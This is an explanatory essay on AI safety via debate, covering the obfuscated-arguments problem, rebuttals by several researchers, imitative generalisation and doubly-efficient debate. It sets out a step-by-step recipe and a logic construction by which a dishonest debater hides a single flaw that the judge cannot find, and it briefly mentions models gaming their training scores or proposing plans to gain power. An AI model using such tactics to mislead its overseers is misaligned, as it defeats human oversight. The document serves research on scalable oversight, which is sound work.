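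As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they had been studying. They published three such argument trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each tree, the dishonest answers to the subquestions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the question above them, so in one tree "yes" to two subquestions is supposed to imply "It speeds up". The argument fails if one of these inferences fails, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it except to look at every node.

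The honest arguments were unwieldy too. The team drew parts of two as trees, and the first had about 30 nodes with less than half of it filled in. The largest disagreement at its leaves was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. Such small differences matter in a long argument. If 30 independent steps are each 96% likely to be right, there is only a 29% chance that all are right.

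The second honest tree had more than 20 nodes, but only one of its branches had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

The team used the same tactic in debates where people wrote whatever they liked. It was less clear how much the tactic helped there, because dishonest debaters already had many other ways to evade criticism.

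The evidence for this is thin, because Barnes and Christiano published examples but no win rates. One commenter noticed that the honest debater in the ball example doubted every part of the argument equally, as would anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false. They asked whether other experts had looked at the trees and tried to find the flaws. The researchers replied, "Not systematically," so we don't know whether another physicist would have found them.

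Barnes said on AXRP that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had made up some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone could become good at the strategy with practice. She felt pessimistic but did not think that others should necessarily be convinced. She also expected the subject to matter. In mechanics, she might suspect an argument about forces when one about energy would be simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The researchers also suggested that AI models might be better at the strategy than people. AISI's list of work for someone to do still includes a dataset of questions on which a dishonest system could use obfuscated arguments successfully.

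### A recipe for obfuscated arguments

A few flawed steps are enough to invalidate an obfuscated argument, in Barnes and Christiano's sense, and the argument is so large that no simple search is likely to find them. The honest debater can then only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A dishonest debater can build such an argument as follows:

1. Find a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
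2. Check that the subclaim is substantial enough to be useful. If it is false but you are allowed to assume it, it should help you support your answer.
3. Check that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same again for whichever of these two claims your opponent disputes.

Suppose a programmer has seen many similar software changes fail and is sure that this one is unsafe, but she hasn't found the fault. Her opponent claims that the new code never receives an empty list, and that if it never does, the change is safe. If the code does receive empty lists, the first claim is false. If it doesn't, the fault must lie elsewhere and the second claim is false. The programmer doesn't know which claim to dispute.

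If she disputes the first claim and the code never receives an empty list, her opponent is defending something true. If she disputes the second and the code does receive empty lists, her opponent is allowed to assume a falsehood for the rest of the debate. A debater who can assume many falsehoods can easily defend another. If the programmer has an even chance of choosing the false claim in each round, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still pursuing a real flaw after ten rounds.

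The dishonest debater can follow the recipe with little work and without knowing where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to reduce the problem, describe the dishonest debater's strategy as computationally efficient, but say an honest opponent has to solve an intractable problem to win. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the opponent as unable to do better than random guessing.

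### One false leaf in four

An example from formal logic shows how the flaw stays hidden. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim *F*. It picks a statement *A* that is 50% likely to be true as far as either debater can tell, and claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. The second claim means "if *A*, then *F*", and it is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. If both claims were true, *F* would follow. Since *F* is false, exactly one of them is false, but neither debater knows which.

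The debater then picks two more statements, *B* and *C*, which are also 50% likely to be true and independent of *A* and of each other. It supports *A* with these two claims:

- (1.1) *B* ⇒ *A*
- (1.2) (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*

It supports *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way:

- (2.1) *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
- (2.2) (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

There are eight equally likely combinations of *A*, *B* and *C*, and *F* is false in all of them.

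| *A* | *B* | *C* | Leaf 1.1 | Leaf 1.2 | Leaf 2.1 | Leaf 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | true | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| true | false | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | true | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | **false** | true | true | true |
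| false | false | true | true | **false** | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | **false** | true | true |

Every row contains exactly one false leaf, and each leaf is false in two of the eight rows, so any given leaf has a 1/4 chance of being false.

The debater can keep splitting claims in the same way. To support any claim *G*, it picks a new statement *S* that is 50% likely to be true and claims *S* ⇒ *G* and (*S* ⇒ *G*) ⇒ *G*. If *G* is true, both claims are true. If *G* is false, exactly one is false, the first if *S* is true and the second if *S* is false. So if the original claim is false, exactly one of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> leaves after *k* levels is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Ten levels give one false leaf in 1,024, and 20 levels give one in 1,048,576.

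The whole tree needs a new statement at every split, but a debate follows only one path, so the dishonest debater has to come up with only *k* statements. To be sure of reaching the false leaf, the honest debater would have to know whether each of those statements is true. If it guesses, its chance of reaching that leaf is 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup>.

This construction also works for a true claim. If an honest debater uses the second kind of split from the start, all 2<sup>*k*</sup> leaves of the tree are true. The tree then has the same shape as a dishonest debater's tree and differs from it in a single leaf.

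The example works only if both debaters are uncertain about the statements, because an honest debater who knows whether *A* is true also knows which half of the tree to dispute. It also doesn't show how a person would judge a leaf, since the truth of a leaf depends on the same uncertain statements. In a real debate, the last claims would have to be simple enough for the judge to assess.

### The RSA-2048 example

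Barnes and Christiano's other example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number, the product of two large primes that are very hard to find. The question is whether it has any prime factor smaller than itself.

The honest debater uses a primality test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and gets the result that RSA-2048 is not prime. To argue that the test is reliable, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test always identifies non-prime numbers correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. It chooses *X* so that the two claims seem equally likely.

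If the honest debater always knew which claim to dispute, it could factor RSA-2048. The smaller factor has at most 1,024 bits, so about 1,024 correct choices in a row would identify it. The debater can't do this, so it can only say that one of the two claims must be wrong because its own argument is right. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument. As both arguments split further, the debaters keep reaching claims that one calls correct and the other calls probably correct. These claims are always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one, where they are wrong only if the range contains a factor.

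Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Its opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof has none, whereas a failure to find a factor would not be evidence of anything. Developers could also forbid arguments that depend on problems like factoring.

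A commenter asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest proof, and nobody replied. For this example, the judge probably could, since Barnes said on AXRP that the proof would not be very long. The post similarly says that if there is enough computation to check that many steps, both debaters can write out their entire proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can look for flaws. The problem is serious only if the honest argument is also too large to check in full. Even when people can read an argument, failing to find a mistake isn't always strong evidence that the argument is correct. Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years.

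### Why the judge can't tell the difference

The judge sees a complicated argument in both the honest and the dishonest case. One debater says a flaw is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument, and the other says there is probably a flaw somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps, all of them will be correct in the honest case, and almost certainly in the dishonest case too.

If the judge trusted every argument until someone pointed to a flaw, dishonest debaters would win with obfuscated arguments, and the protocol would not be sound. If the judge instead rejected large arguments whenever the opponent claimed there was a flaw somewhere, honest debaters would lose with correct arguments, and the protocol would not be complete.

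Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. One possibility was that an obfuscated argument isn't the debater's real reason for its view, but an honest debater often can't give its real reasons either. If it used intuition or a shortcut, it has to justify this to the judge or replace it with a longer argument. Another possibility was that obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step being right, but this is also true of many honest arguments.

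The honest debater could still win if it convinced the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. The RSA example is easy because the honest debater can do this. On other questions, the opponent might have missed a flaw, or the honest debater may not know whether it would have. Even if the honest debater does know, it may know only from experience with many similar problems, which it can't turn into an argument for the judge.

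A commenter suggested holding a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated, and the researchers agreed that this was the natural next step. But they worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion would be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messier than another but be unable to show why. The dishonest debater doesn't have to fool this expert as long as the argument doesn't look suspicious to the judge.

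A dishonest debater can also start the second debate, by accusing an honest argument of being so large and fragile that nobody could find a mistake in it. The accusation may be true. The honest debater would then have to show that its opponent could have found a mistake, which may take another long argument. A second debate therefore helps only when deciding whether a mistake could be found is much easier than answering the original question, as it is for RSA-2048.

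Rohin Shah was somewhat more hopeful in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* in January 2021. He wasn't sure the problem would come up in practice, and he thought techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it. But he said he was confused about how the two would interact and wanted to see more work on it.

### Which large arguments can survive random checks

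If the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is, it can choose a branch at random at every fork. In a balanced tree, this amounts to checking one random leaf per debate. Whether these checks are enough depends on the share of leaves that must be false for the conclusion to be wrong.

Suppose an argument is robust enough that its conclusion can be wrong only if at least 1% of its leaves are false. If the conclusion is wrong, a random leaf is true with a probability of at most 0.99, and *n* independent random leaves are all true with a probability of at most 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls below 1% at *n* = 459, so 459 random checks will find a false leaf with at least 99% probability, whether the tree has a million leaves or 2<sup>100</sup>.

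If a single false leaf among a million is enough to make the conclusion wrong, the same confidence takes about 4.6 million random checks. That is more than the number of leaves because random checks sometimes repeat a leaf. A checker who never repeated one would still need 990,000 checks.

| Leaves in the tree | False leaves needed to make the conclusion wrong | Random checks for a 99% chance of finding one |
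|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4,603 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | 459 |
| 2<sup>100</sup> | 1% of all leaves | 459 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 4.6 million |
| 2<sup>100</sup> | 1 | about 5.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

Random checking can therefore support small arguments, where most or all of the leaves can be checked, and robust ones, whose conclusions are wrong only if many leaves are false. The prime count has too many leaves for that much checking, and a single wrong leaf makes the total wrong. The obfuscated argument from formal logic is just as fragile.

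These figures assume that the judge evaluates every leaf correctly. If the judge wrongly rejects one true leaf in a thousand, then 4.6 million checks of a correct argument will produce about 4,600 false alarms. A dishonest argument with one false leaf in a million will produce about the same number, plus four or five correct rejections. The judge's errors would hide the difference between the two arguments even if there were enough computation to run all the debates.

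Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may still let people verify arguments they couldn't understand unaided, but that these arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. This is why they expected debate between polynomial-time debaters to reach only the complexity class MA. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. They thought that supervising such decisions would require either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or a way to trust what models learn from data without checking it in each debate.

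### The same problem in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, a training method proposed by Christiano, meets the same obstacle even though it has no dishonest opponent. A person splits a hard question into easier ones for a model trained to imitate people answering such questions. A new model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, and repeating this produces a model that stands in for a very large tree of questions. The method can go wrong when a split includes questions that the model can't answer. Someone who wants to know whether RSA-2048 has prime factors might ask whether there are any below *X* and whether there are any above it. A model that can't find the factors might answer "no" to both, which would make the combined answer wrong. The researchers explained under their post that they can't always tell a split that leads to a wrong answer from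 one that leads to a right answer without unpacking the entire tree.

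## What is lost if every argument must be written out in full

A reader commenting on Barnes and Christiano's post on obfuscated arguments asked why debaters shouldn't have to commit to a detailed written argument before the debate starts. Each would write in language the judge understands and read the other's argument beforehand. During the debate, each could quote short passages from the other's text. The honest debater would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If it quoted a statement as unsupported, its opponent would have to answer with the sentences that support it.

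Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined running debate in practice. But it covers only questions whose argument is short enough for the debaters to write down. If the debaters run in polynomial time, she wrote, "this gives us MA, not PSPACE as originally hoped".

The proposal takes away the dishonest debater's main advantage, which in the example from formal logic was that it had to invent only one statement per level. To write out a tree with 20 levels, it would have to invent 1,048,575 statements and continue until the judge could check every leaf. The honest debater could then find the false leaf by checking them one by one. With 100 levels, the dishonest debater couldn't finish writing, but neither could an honest debater with a correct argument of that size, so the method gives up correct arguments that are too large to write out.

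Barnes had thought of something similar while working on ambiguous language. She said on AXRP that she had wanted debaters to write down every claim they might need and then argue only by referring to that list. She dropped the idea because nobody can list everything they might have to say to an opponent looking for a question the list doesn't answer. She discussed this with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and she suggested what became cross-examination. It holds the argument fixed without anyone writing it down, though a debater with limited computation may still be unable to search that argument.

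### Why written arguments lead to MA

Suppose a question has size *n* and a debater runs for at most *p*(*n*) computation steps, where *p* is a polynomial. The debater can't write more than *p*(*n*) symbols, so its argument has at most *p*(*n*) human-checkable steps. In the theory, an algorithm replaces the judge. It assesses one human-checkable step in polynomial time and may toss coins.

Without an opponent, the judge has to read the whole argument. Checking it takes at most *p*(*n*) times the work of checking one step, which is still polynomial. If the right answer is yes and has a written argument, that argument passes every check. If the right answer is no, every argument for yes contains at least one bad step, because correct steps can't lead to a false conclusion. The question is therefore in MA, short for Merlin-Arthur, where Merlin supplies a proof and Arthur, who has only ordinary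 abilities and some coins to toss, checks it. If the judge never needs the coins, the question is in NP.

The judge's coin tosses can cause errors, but repeating each check makes them rarer. Suppose an argument has a million steps and the judge's verdict on any step is wrong one time in three. If the judge repeats each check 269 times with fresh coin tosses and takes the majority verdict, the chance of error on a single step falls below one in three million. The chance of any wrong verdict in the whole argument is then below one in three. This works for an algorithm whose errors come from its coin tosses, but it may not work for a person, who may misunderstand a step the same way every time.

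The opponent saves the judge a great deal of time. If a person needs one minute per step, a million steps take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. If the opponent names a single step, the judge needs one minute. But this doesn't enlarge the class. The debater who wrote argument *w* should win exactly when

∀*i* ≤ *p*(*n*): step *i* of *w* is correct.

There are only *p*(*n*) values of *i*, so the judge could have gone through them all without help.

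Debate could settle more questions if a reply could add content of its own. Suppose the question is whether some logic circuit with at most *k* gates gives the same output as a larger circuit on every 100-bit input. One debater writes the smaller circuit, and the other replies with an input on which the two circuits disagree. The judge can easily test that input but can't go through all 2<sup>100</sup> possible replies. Random testing won't help much either, because the circuits may disagree on only one input. If the debaters have unlimited computation, this kind of exchange can settle any question in Σ<sub>2</sub>P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but an opponent limited to polynomial time may never find an input on which the circuits disagree.

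Barnes and Christiano went further than the reply to the reader. They believed that polynomial-time debaters can't settle questions outside MA in recursive debate either, because people can trust only conclusions that the honest debater has enough computation to verify. On AXRP, Barnes explained the simplest case, a large argument in which every subclaim has to be true. If the opponent has no idea where the flaw is, it might as well choose branches at random, so one debater and a random checker would be as good as two debaters.

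The general case is harder because an argument may offer several alternatives, only one of which has to work. If a debater claims that at least one of ten keys opens a lock, checking one key at random will usually fail even though the claim is true. Barnes said she had more or less given up on the proofs of equivalence and still wasn't sure that everything was right. The limit of MA follows from the definitions for written-out debate, but for recursive debate between bounded debaters it was an unproved claim in April 2021.

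### Finding the argument and defending a "no"

Merlin has unlimited computing power, unlike real debaters. The values that make a formula true are a short written argument that it is satisfiable, but a debater has to find them first. Many questions in MA have short arguments that no polynomial-time debater is likely to find.

Training could narrow this gap because developers can spend far more computation on training a model than the model spends on one answer. It could teach the model general methods for finding arguments, or facts it can reuse. But solving one hard formula seldom helps to solve another, so we can't expect training to supply an argument for every question in MA. When the reader asked how training and answering affected the claim about MA, Barnes said she meant only that the method takes time proportional to the length of the argument.

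A "no" causes a different difficulty. If the dishonest debater wrongly says that a formula can't be satisfied, the honest debater must refute this by writing down values that satisfy it. If it can't find them, the wrong answer stands. If "no" is the right answer, the honest debater may have nothing to write, because nobody knows how to write a short argument for every unsatisfiable formula. In both cases, the judge sees a "no" that the other side hasn't refuted, which is good evidence for "no" only if the other side would have found a refutation if one existed.

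The judge could instead demand a written argument for either answer, but the method would then cover only questions whose right answer has a short argument, whether that answer is yes or no. Even then, the debaters may be unable to find the argument. One such question is whether RSA-2048, the product of two large primes from the earlier example, has a prime factor below some number *X*. The same short argument proves either answer. The debater writes down the two primes, and the judge checks that both are prime, multiplies them to confirm that they give RSA-2048, and compares the smaller one with *X*. The debaters can't write this argument because they don't know the primes.

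Barnes's description of a debate about a plan has the same asymmetry. One copy of a model argues that the plan has good consequences, and another argues that the first copy proposed it to gain power. The judge rejects the plan if the second copy can substantiate this, and accepts it if the second copy can't and the plan otherwise looks good. Showing that a plan is harmful may take only one harmful consequence, whereas showing that it is safe requires covering every consequence. How far the judge can trust an unrefuted plan therefore depends on how good the second copy is at finding harm.

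### Experts who are right but can't prove it to a layperson

Barnes and Christiano admitted that complaining about MA might seem academic, but they thought this limit had caused serious problems in their experiments with people and might cause more with AI models. They argued that human experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write a reasonably short argument that supports that confidence and that a layperson can check at every step.

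Experts use concepts that laypeople don't have. An argument that takes three sentences between two physicists may take hundreds of steps without those concepts, and each step has to be very reliable. Experts also often trust a concept because it has served them well, and they may have no argument from simpler principles to replace this experience.

Suppose a physicist has learned from a million problems that an argument about energy is more likely to succeed than an argument about forces. Barnes explained on AXRP how recursive debate would handle this rule. The physicist claims how often the rule worked in each half of the examples, the opponent disputes one of the two figures, and they keep splitting the disputed half until they reach a single example. But the debaters would need to know how well the rule did in every part of the data, and an efficient learner doesn't keep that information.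 Writing the argument out would be no easier, since the physicist would have to list all one million examples whenever the rule came up.

How much this matters depends on what debate is for. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that lets people learn everything a model knows. If a model recommends a plan because of some consequence, they wanted people to be able to find out about that consequence and train the model not to make such plans. By this standard, the method falls short whenever a model knows something that can't be written as an argument. Barnes was less sure that people need to know everything. She hoped they don't, but she found it "kind of a scary position" to deal with a model that knows things it doesn't reveal.

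Barnes also said that she and Christiano mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI systems with debate itself. They expected something closer to iterated amplification, and studied debate because it has basically the same limits and is easier to test with people. For them, then, the loss affected more than one training method. Barnes thought Irving was more inclined to expect a method that looks like debate.

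### Settling for part of what a model knows

Three weeks after the post, Richard Ngo (2021) argued in *Why I'm excited about Debate* that its results were not too discouraging. He called the goal of reaching all of a model's knowledge unrealistic, because people can't put all of their own knowledge into words even when they try to cooperate, and he wasn't sure what success would mean. He thought reliable access to part of a model's knowledge would already be useful. To prevent a catastrophe, people only need reasoning good enough to detect it, which should be much easier than finding the truth about every subtle question.

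He also thought the physics experiments were weak evidence, because the puzzles are meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse even people with doctorates in physics. Someone who can solve a puzzle one way often can't evaluate another way of solving it. Ngo suggested that experts might learn to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice.

Ngo's most practical suggestion was to let debaters make predictions. He pointed out that people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, but the scientific and industrial revolutions came soon after they began to rely on predictions. The physicist in the example above could predict that arguments about energy will solve more of the next 50 puzzles than arguments about forces. The judge could check this without hearing about the other million. A test like this can replace a long written argument when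 the question comes up repeatedly and the result arrives quickly. It is much less useful for a single plan whose harm would appear only after people carried it out.

Ngo kept the original hope for exponentially large trees, rather than fall back on written arguments, because he expected the debaters to model the unexplored branches "to the best of their (superhuman) abilities". He compared this to a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every statement. An honest debater might still lose because of a small mistake, but developers can run the same debate many times to reduce the effect of luck. But repetition doesn't help if the whole team lacks the knowledge needed to find the flaw, and Ngo had no argument that this would be rare. He accepted that debate fails on some problems, such as cryptographic ones, and considered it an open question how many interesting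 problems are like them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection in the comments. He wrote that people's ability to recognise good arguments developed in response to other people's attempts to persuade them, and that it will fail if a much more powerful system searches for sentences that people rate highly. Ngo mostly agreed, but hoped that debate would let people evaluate more complex arguments than they can now for long enough to help find a better method.

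Another commenter replied that he wouldn't expect this problem if a system could output only single steps of a mathematical proof and people judged each step without seeing the others. Harder theorems need more steps, but the steps don't have to become harder. This is also the best practical case for written-out debate, because the judge never has to follow the whole proof, even if it has a million steps and is far too long for a person to follow unaided. It is much less clear whether this is possible for questions about policy or morality, because people don't agree on what counts as a valid step in those arguments.

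### Demski's comparison with NP

Abram Demski also thought the comparison with PSPACE overstated what debate can do, but his objection concerned the judge. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he pointed out that the 2018 theory gives the judge limited computing power but perfect judgment. He wanted a model in which a dishonest debater can fool the judge.

Demski gave the example of an AI system that helps someone plan a short route through many cities. With a perfect judge, one statement is enough for a problem like this in NP, because the system states a route and the judge adds up the distances. Demski then imagined a judge who approves any route that the system describes as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distances. With this judge, one statement achieves very little, since the most persuasive statement may have nothing to do with the length of the route. But if the judge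 recognises the mistake when someone explains it well enough, a second debater can correct the verdict. This judge therefore needs two statements to solve problems in NP, which a perfect judge can solve with one.

Demski's argument therefore depends on defeaters, his term for explanations that show the judge why a proposal or an argument is bad. He assumed that every bad argument has one, including every bad defeater. In his example, someone finds $100 and asks two systems how to spend it. One suggests a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge rules on each contribution as it comes, assuming that nobody will refute it.

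Demski had a second reason to doubt the comparison with PSPACE. In the prime-counting debate, the judge must provisionally accept counts for enormous ranges that nobody has checked, on the assumption that an honest opponent would have objected to a wrong one. Demski found this strange behavior for a human judge. He wanted the judge to assess each claim on its merits, without assuming either debater could justify it. Such a judge can't verify the answer to a question much beyond NP. Demski did not rule out that debate could approximate PSPACE if training produced honest debaters. He also suggested the judge could hold further debates to help decide the first one, which might extend the method beyond NP.

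Rohin Shah, who had summarised the obfuscated-arguments post for the Alignment Newsletter, disagreed with much of this in the comments. He first argued that one statement is enough for NP as long as the judge may answer "I don't know". Demski replied with the example of the route, and Shah accepted that one statement would not be enough for that kind of judge. But Shah saw complexity classes as giving an intuition of how strongly a method amplifies a person's abilities, and he didn't think anyone used them to prove that debate is safe in messy situations. Demski said he had assumed people meant the comparison as evidence about messier situations too.

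Shah's more serious objection was that if every honest argument also has a dishonest defeater that convinces the judge, nothing in the game distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome. Demski agreed. He had proposed a rule that gives one point for a successful defeater and takes two from the debater it defeats, so that a beaten debater would rather concede than keep lying. After the discussion, he added a note to his essay saying he had not given much of an argument for preferring this rule. He still hoped dishonest defeaters would be harder to find than honest ones during training.

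Demski's fallible judge also matters when the argument is written out in full. If the judge would have noticed the bad step by reading the whole argument, the opponent only saves time. A judge who would miss the step but recognise the mistake once someone explains it can't reach the right verdict without the opponent. Writing out the argument makes the flaw available to both debaters, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will see it.

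### Learning the prior

Christiano proposed another way to handle knowledge that comes from data. Researchers call it learning the prior or imitative generalisation. People would check a general description of what the data show and then use it to answer new questions, so they would not have to check an argument for each answer.

Barnes explained the idea on AXRP with pictures of dogs. Some pictures have labels that name the breed, others have none, and the people who could label them know what dogs are but nothing about breeds. Suppose every husky in the labelled pictures is standing on snow. A neural network trained on them may learn that snow means "husky" and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. Imitative generalisation searches for a written guidebook instead:

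1. People judge how plausible a possible guidebook is before they see how well it works.
2. They use it to label the pictures whose breeds are already known, and the developers compare the results with the correct labels.
3. The search looks for the guidebook with the best combination of plausibility and accuracy.
4. People use that guidebook to label the new pictures, and a model learns to imitate them.

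In mathematical terms, the search looks for a guidebook *z* that maximises

log *P*(*z*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*).

The first term is people's judgment of how likely *z* is to be right, which statisticians call a prior. Each term in the sum measures how much probability people using *z* would give to the correct label *y*<sub>*i*</sub> for picture *x*<sub>*i*</sub>. If one guidebook says that huskies are grey and fluffy like wolves and another says that they appear on snow, both may fit the labelled pictures equally well. The choice between them then depends on the prior, which is higher for the first because people will find it more plausible.

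Good evidence can still outweigh the prior. Suppose people consider the first guidebook 100 times as likely as the second. If the second guidebook gives a picture's correct label a probability of 99% and the first gives it 1%, that picture favours the second by 99 to 1. Two such pictures favour it by 9,801 to 1, which outweighs the prior.

The model in the last step only has to imitate people on pictures like those they have just labelled, and those people can check its answers at any time. Barnes's main worry about ordinary training was that a network might do well by reasoning about the training process and how to get a high score. If some labels are wrong, such a network will even outperform one that honestly models the world, because it will also predict the mistakes.

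A guidebook to physics or history would be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need debate to assess it. For example, one debater could point to an implausible passage and the other could defend it. Training would produce the guidebook in one pass through the data. Later debates could end at a step of reasoning or at a claim in the guidebook. If two debaters disagreed about whether energy or forces make for better arguments, they could look up the answer instead of going through a million examples again.

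Nobody knew how to make this practical. There are far too many possible guidebooks for people to assess one by one. Models could learn to predict people's judgments, but text is a very inefficient way to store what a neural network knows. Barnes gave the example of writing down everything AlphaFold has learned about proteins. Searching for such a text would be slow, and people wouldn't understand the result. A guidebook could also consist of a single instruction to copy a large neural network. It would fit the labels extremely well, but people would again be trusting a network they can't inspect. To prevent this, people would have to consider the instruction so implausible that a guidebook explaining what the network knows would be chosen instead.

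One possible compromise was to make the guidebook a neural network with notes on what its parts do. Training would adjust the network and the notes together, so that people who relied on the notes could label the pictures correctly. If a note described a part as a detector of pointed ears when it responded to boats, people would label dogs wrongly and the guidebook would get a poor score. If the part used to recognise huskies responded only to snow, people would see this in the notes and become suspicious. Barnes thought this came close to the hard problems of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

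In April 2021, Barnes described imitative generalisation as the right sort of direction but said that no version they had in mind seemed likely to work. Christiano was "vaguely optimistic" that something would work. By then Barnes had stopped working on debate, and Christiano was starting a research organisation to think about such problems.

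## 2023 to 2026: what a written-out argument costs the debaters and the judge

Barnes's answer to the reader settled which questions written-out debate can cover, but not how much work the debaters and the judge must do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated this in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Their motivating example is a language model that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But paying a lawyer to read a whole contract every time the model needs feedback would be far too expensive. The researchers wanted a debate in which people read a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

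### An honest debater with a time limit

Definition 4.1 in the paper describes a debate protocol as three programs: an honest debater *A* who argues for "yes", an honest debater *B* who argues for "no", and a judge *V*. Completeness requires that when the correct answer is "yes", *A* convinces the judge with a probability of at least *c*, a threshold above 1/2. Soundness requires that when the correct answer is "no", *B* keeps the probability that the judge accepts "yes" to at most *s*, a threshold below 1/2. A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does much less work than that. A dishonest debater has no time limit. The judge's time may grow only in proportion to the length of the original question and of each question to a human, and the number of questions to humans should ideally stay constant.

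The honest debater has a time limit because, in the earlier theory, it could win by trying every possible solution to a problem, which no real model can do. The dishonest debater is not held to this limit. Where a protocol meets the definition, Irving's claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie becomes a theorem about computation.

The human-judgment oracle can also represent other outside information, such as a search result or a sensor reading. During training, human raters answer the judge's questions, and the debaters can misreport their predictions of those answers. After training, the models still debate, but no person takes part. Users trust *A*'s answer unless *B* points out a flaw.

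### Writing every step and disputing one

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn and gives a model a plan in plain English. The model should search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse those trials statistically. Some of these steps are mechanical, but others, such as deciding whether a flaw is clear, require human judgment.

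If the plan takes *T* steps in all, and *A* claims that it ends in "yes", the debate goes like this:

1. *A* writes down the result of every step.
2. *B* names one step whose result is wrong and lists the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person if it calls for judgment. *A* wins if the step is right, and *B* wins if it is wrong.

An honest *A* writes the true record, so every step passes. If the right answer is "no", a dishonest *A* has to end its record with a false result, so its record must differ from the true one somewhere. *B* carries out the plan itself and compares the two records. At the first step where they differ, everything the step depends on is still correct, so the result *A* wrote can't follow from it, and *B* wins by naming that step.

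Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their bounds in O-notation, which gives the rate of growth and leaves out constant factors. The honest debaters need O(*T* log *T*) time. The judge needs O(*l* log *T*) time, where *l* is the length of a question to a human, and asks O(1) questions, a number that doesn't depend on *T* and is at most one in this protocol. The log *T* factor comes from keeping track of positions, since it takes about 20 bits to identify one of a million steps. The honest debaters' work is on the order of 20 million operations for a million steps and 30 billion for a billion steps.

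A dishonest debater can't use an obfuscated argument here, because it has to commit to all *T* results before *B* replies, and *B* can work out the correct result of each step. Even with unlimited time to compose the record, the dishonest debater can at best hide one wrong entry among the *T*. *B* will find it in a single pass, which takes time roughly proportional to the length of the argument.

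### Midpoints and refereed delegation

The judge in this protocol must be able to look up single entries in a record it never reads in full. A judge who reads everything the debaters write can instead use the midpoint debate from the long-simulation example, in which *A* gives the midpoints and *B* chooses which half to dispute.

The honest debaters again need O(*T* log *T*) time. *B* may have to run both halves in the first round, which takes *T* steps. The second round takes *T*/2, the third *T*/4, and so on, so the total stays below 2*T*. The judge reads one whole state per round, so it needs O(*S* log *T*) time, where *S* is the amount of memory the computation uses. For a computation with a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20,000 bits. If the computation used a gigabyte of memory, the judge would read about 160 billion bits.

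In the 2018 theory, the same debate could settle the outcome of a simulation with 2<sup>100</sup> steps. The new theorem applies to that simulation too, but the honest debater would have to do at least 2<sup>100</sup> steps of work. Defending a right answer takes little more work than computing it, so the theorem doesn't help when nobody can compute the answer.

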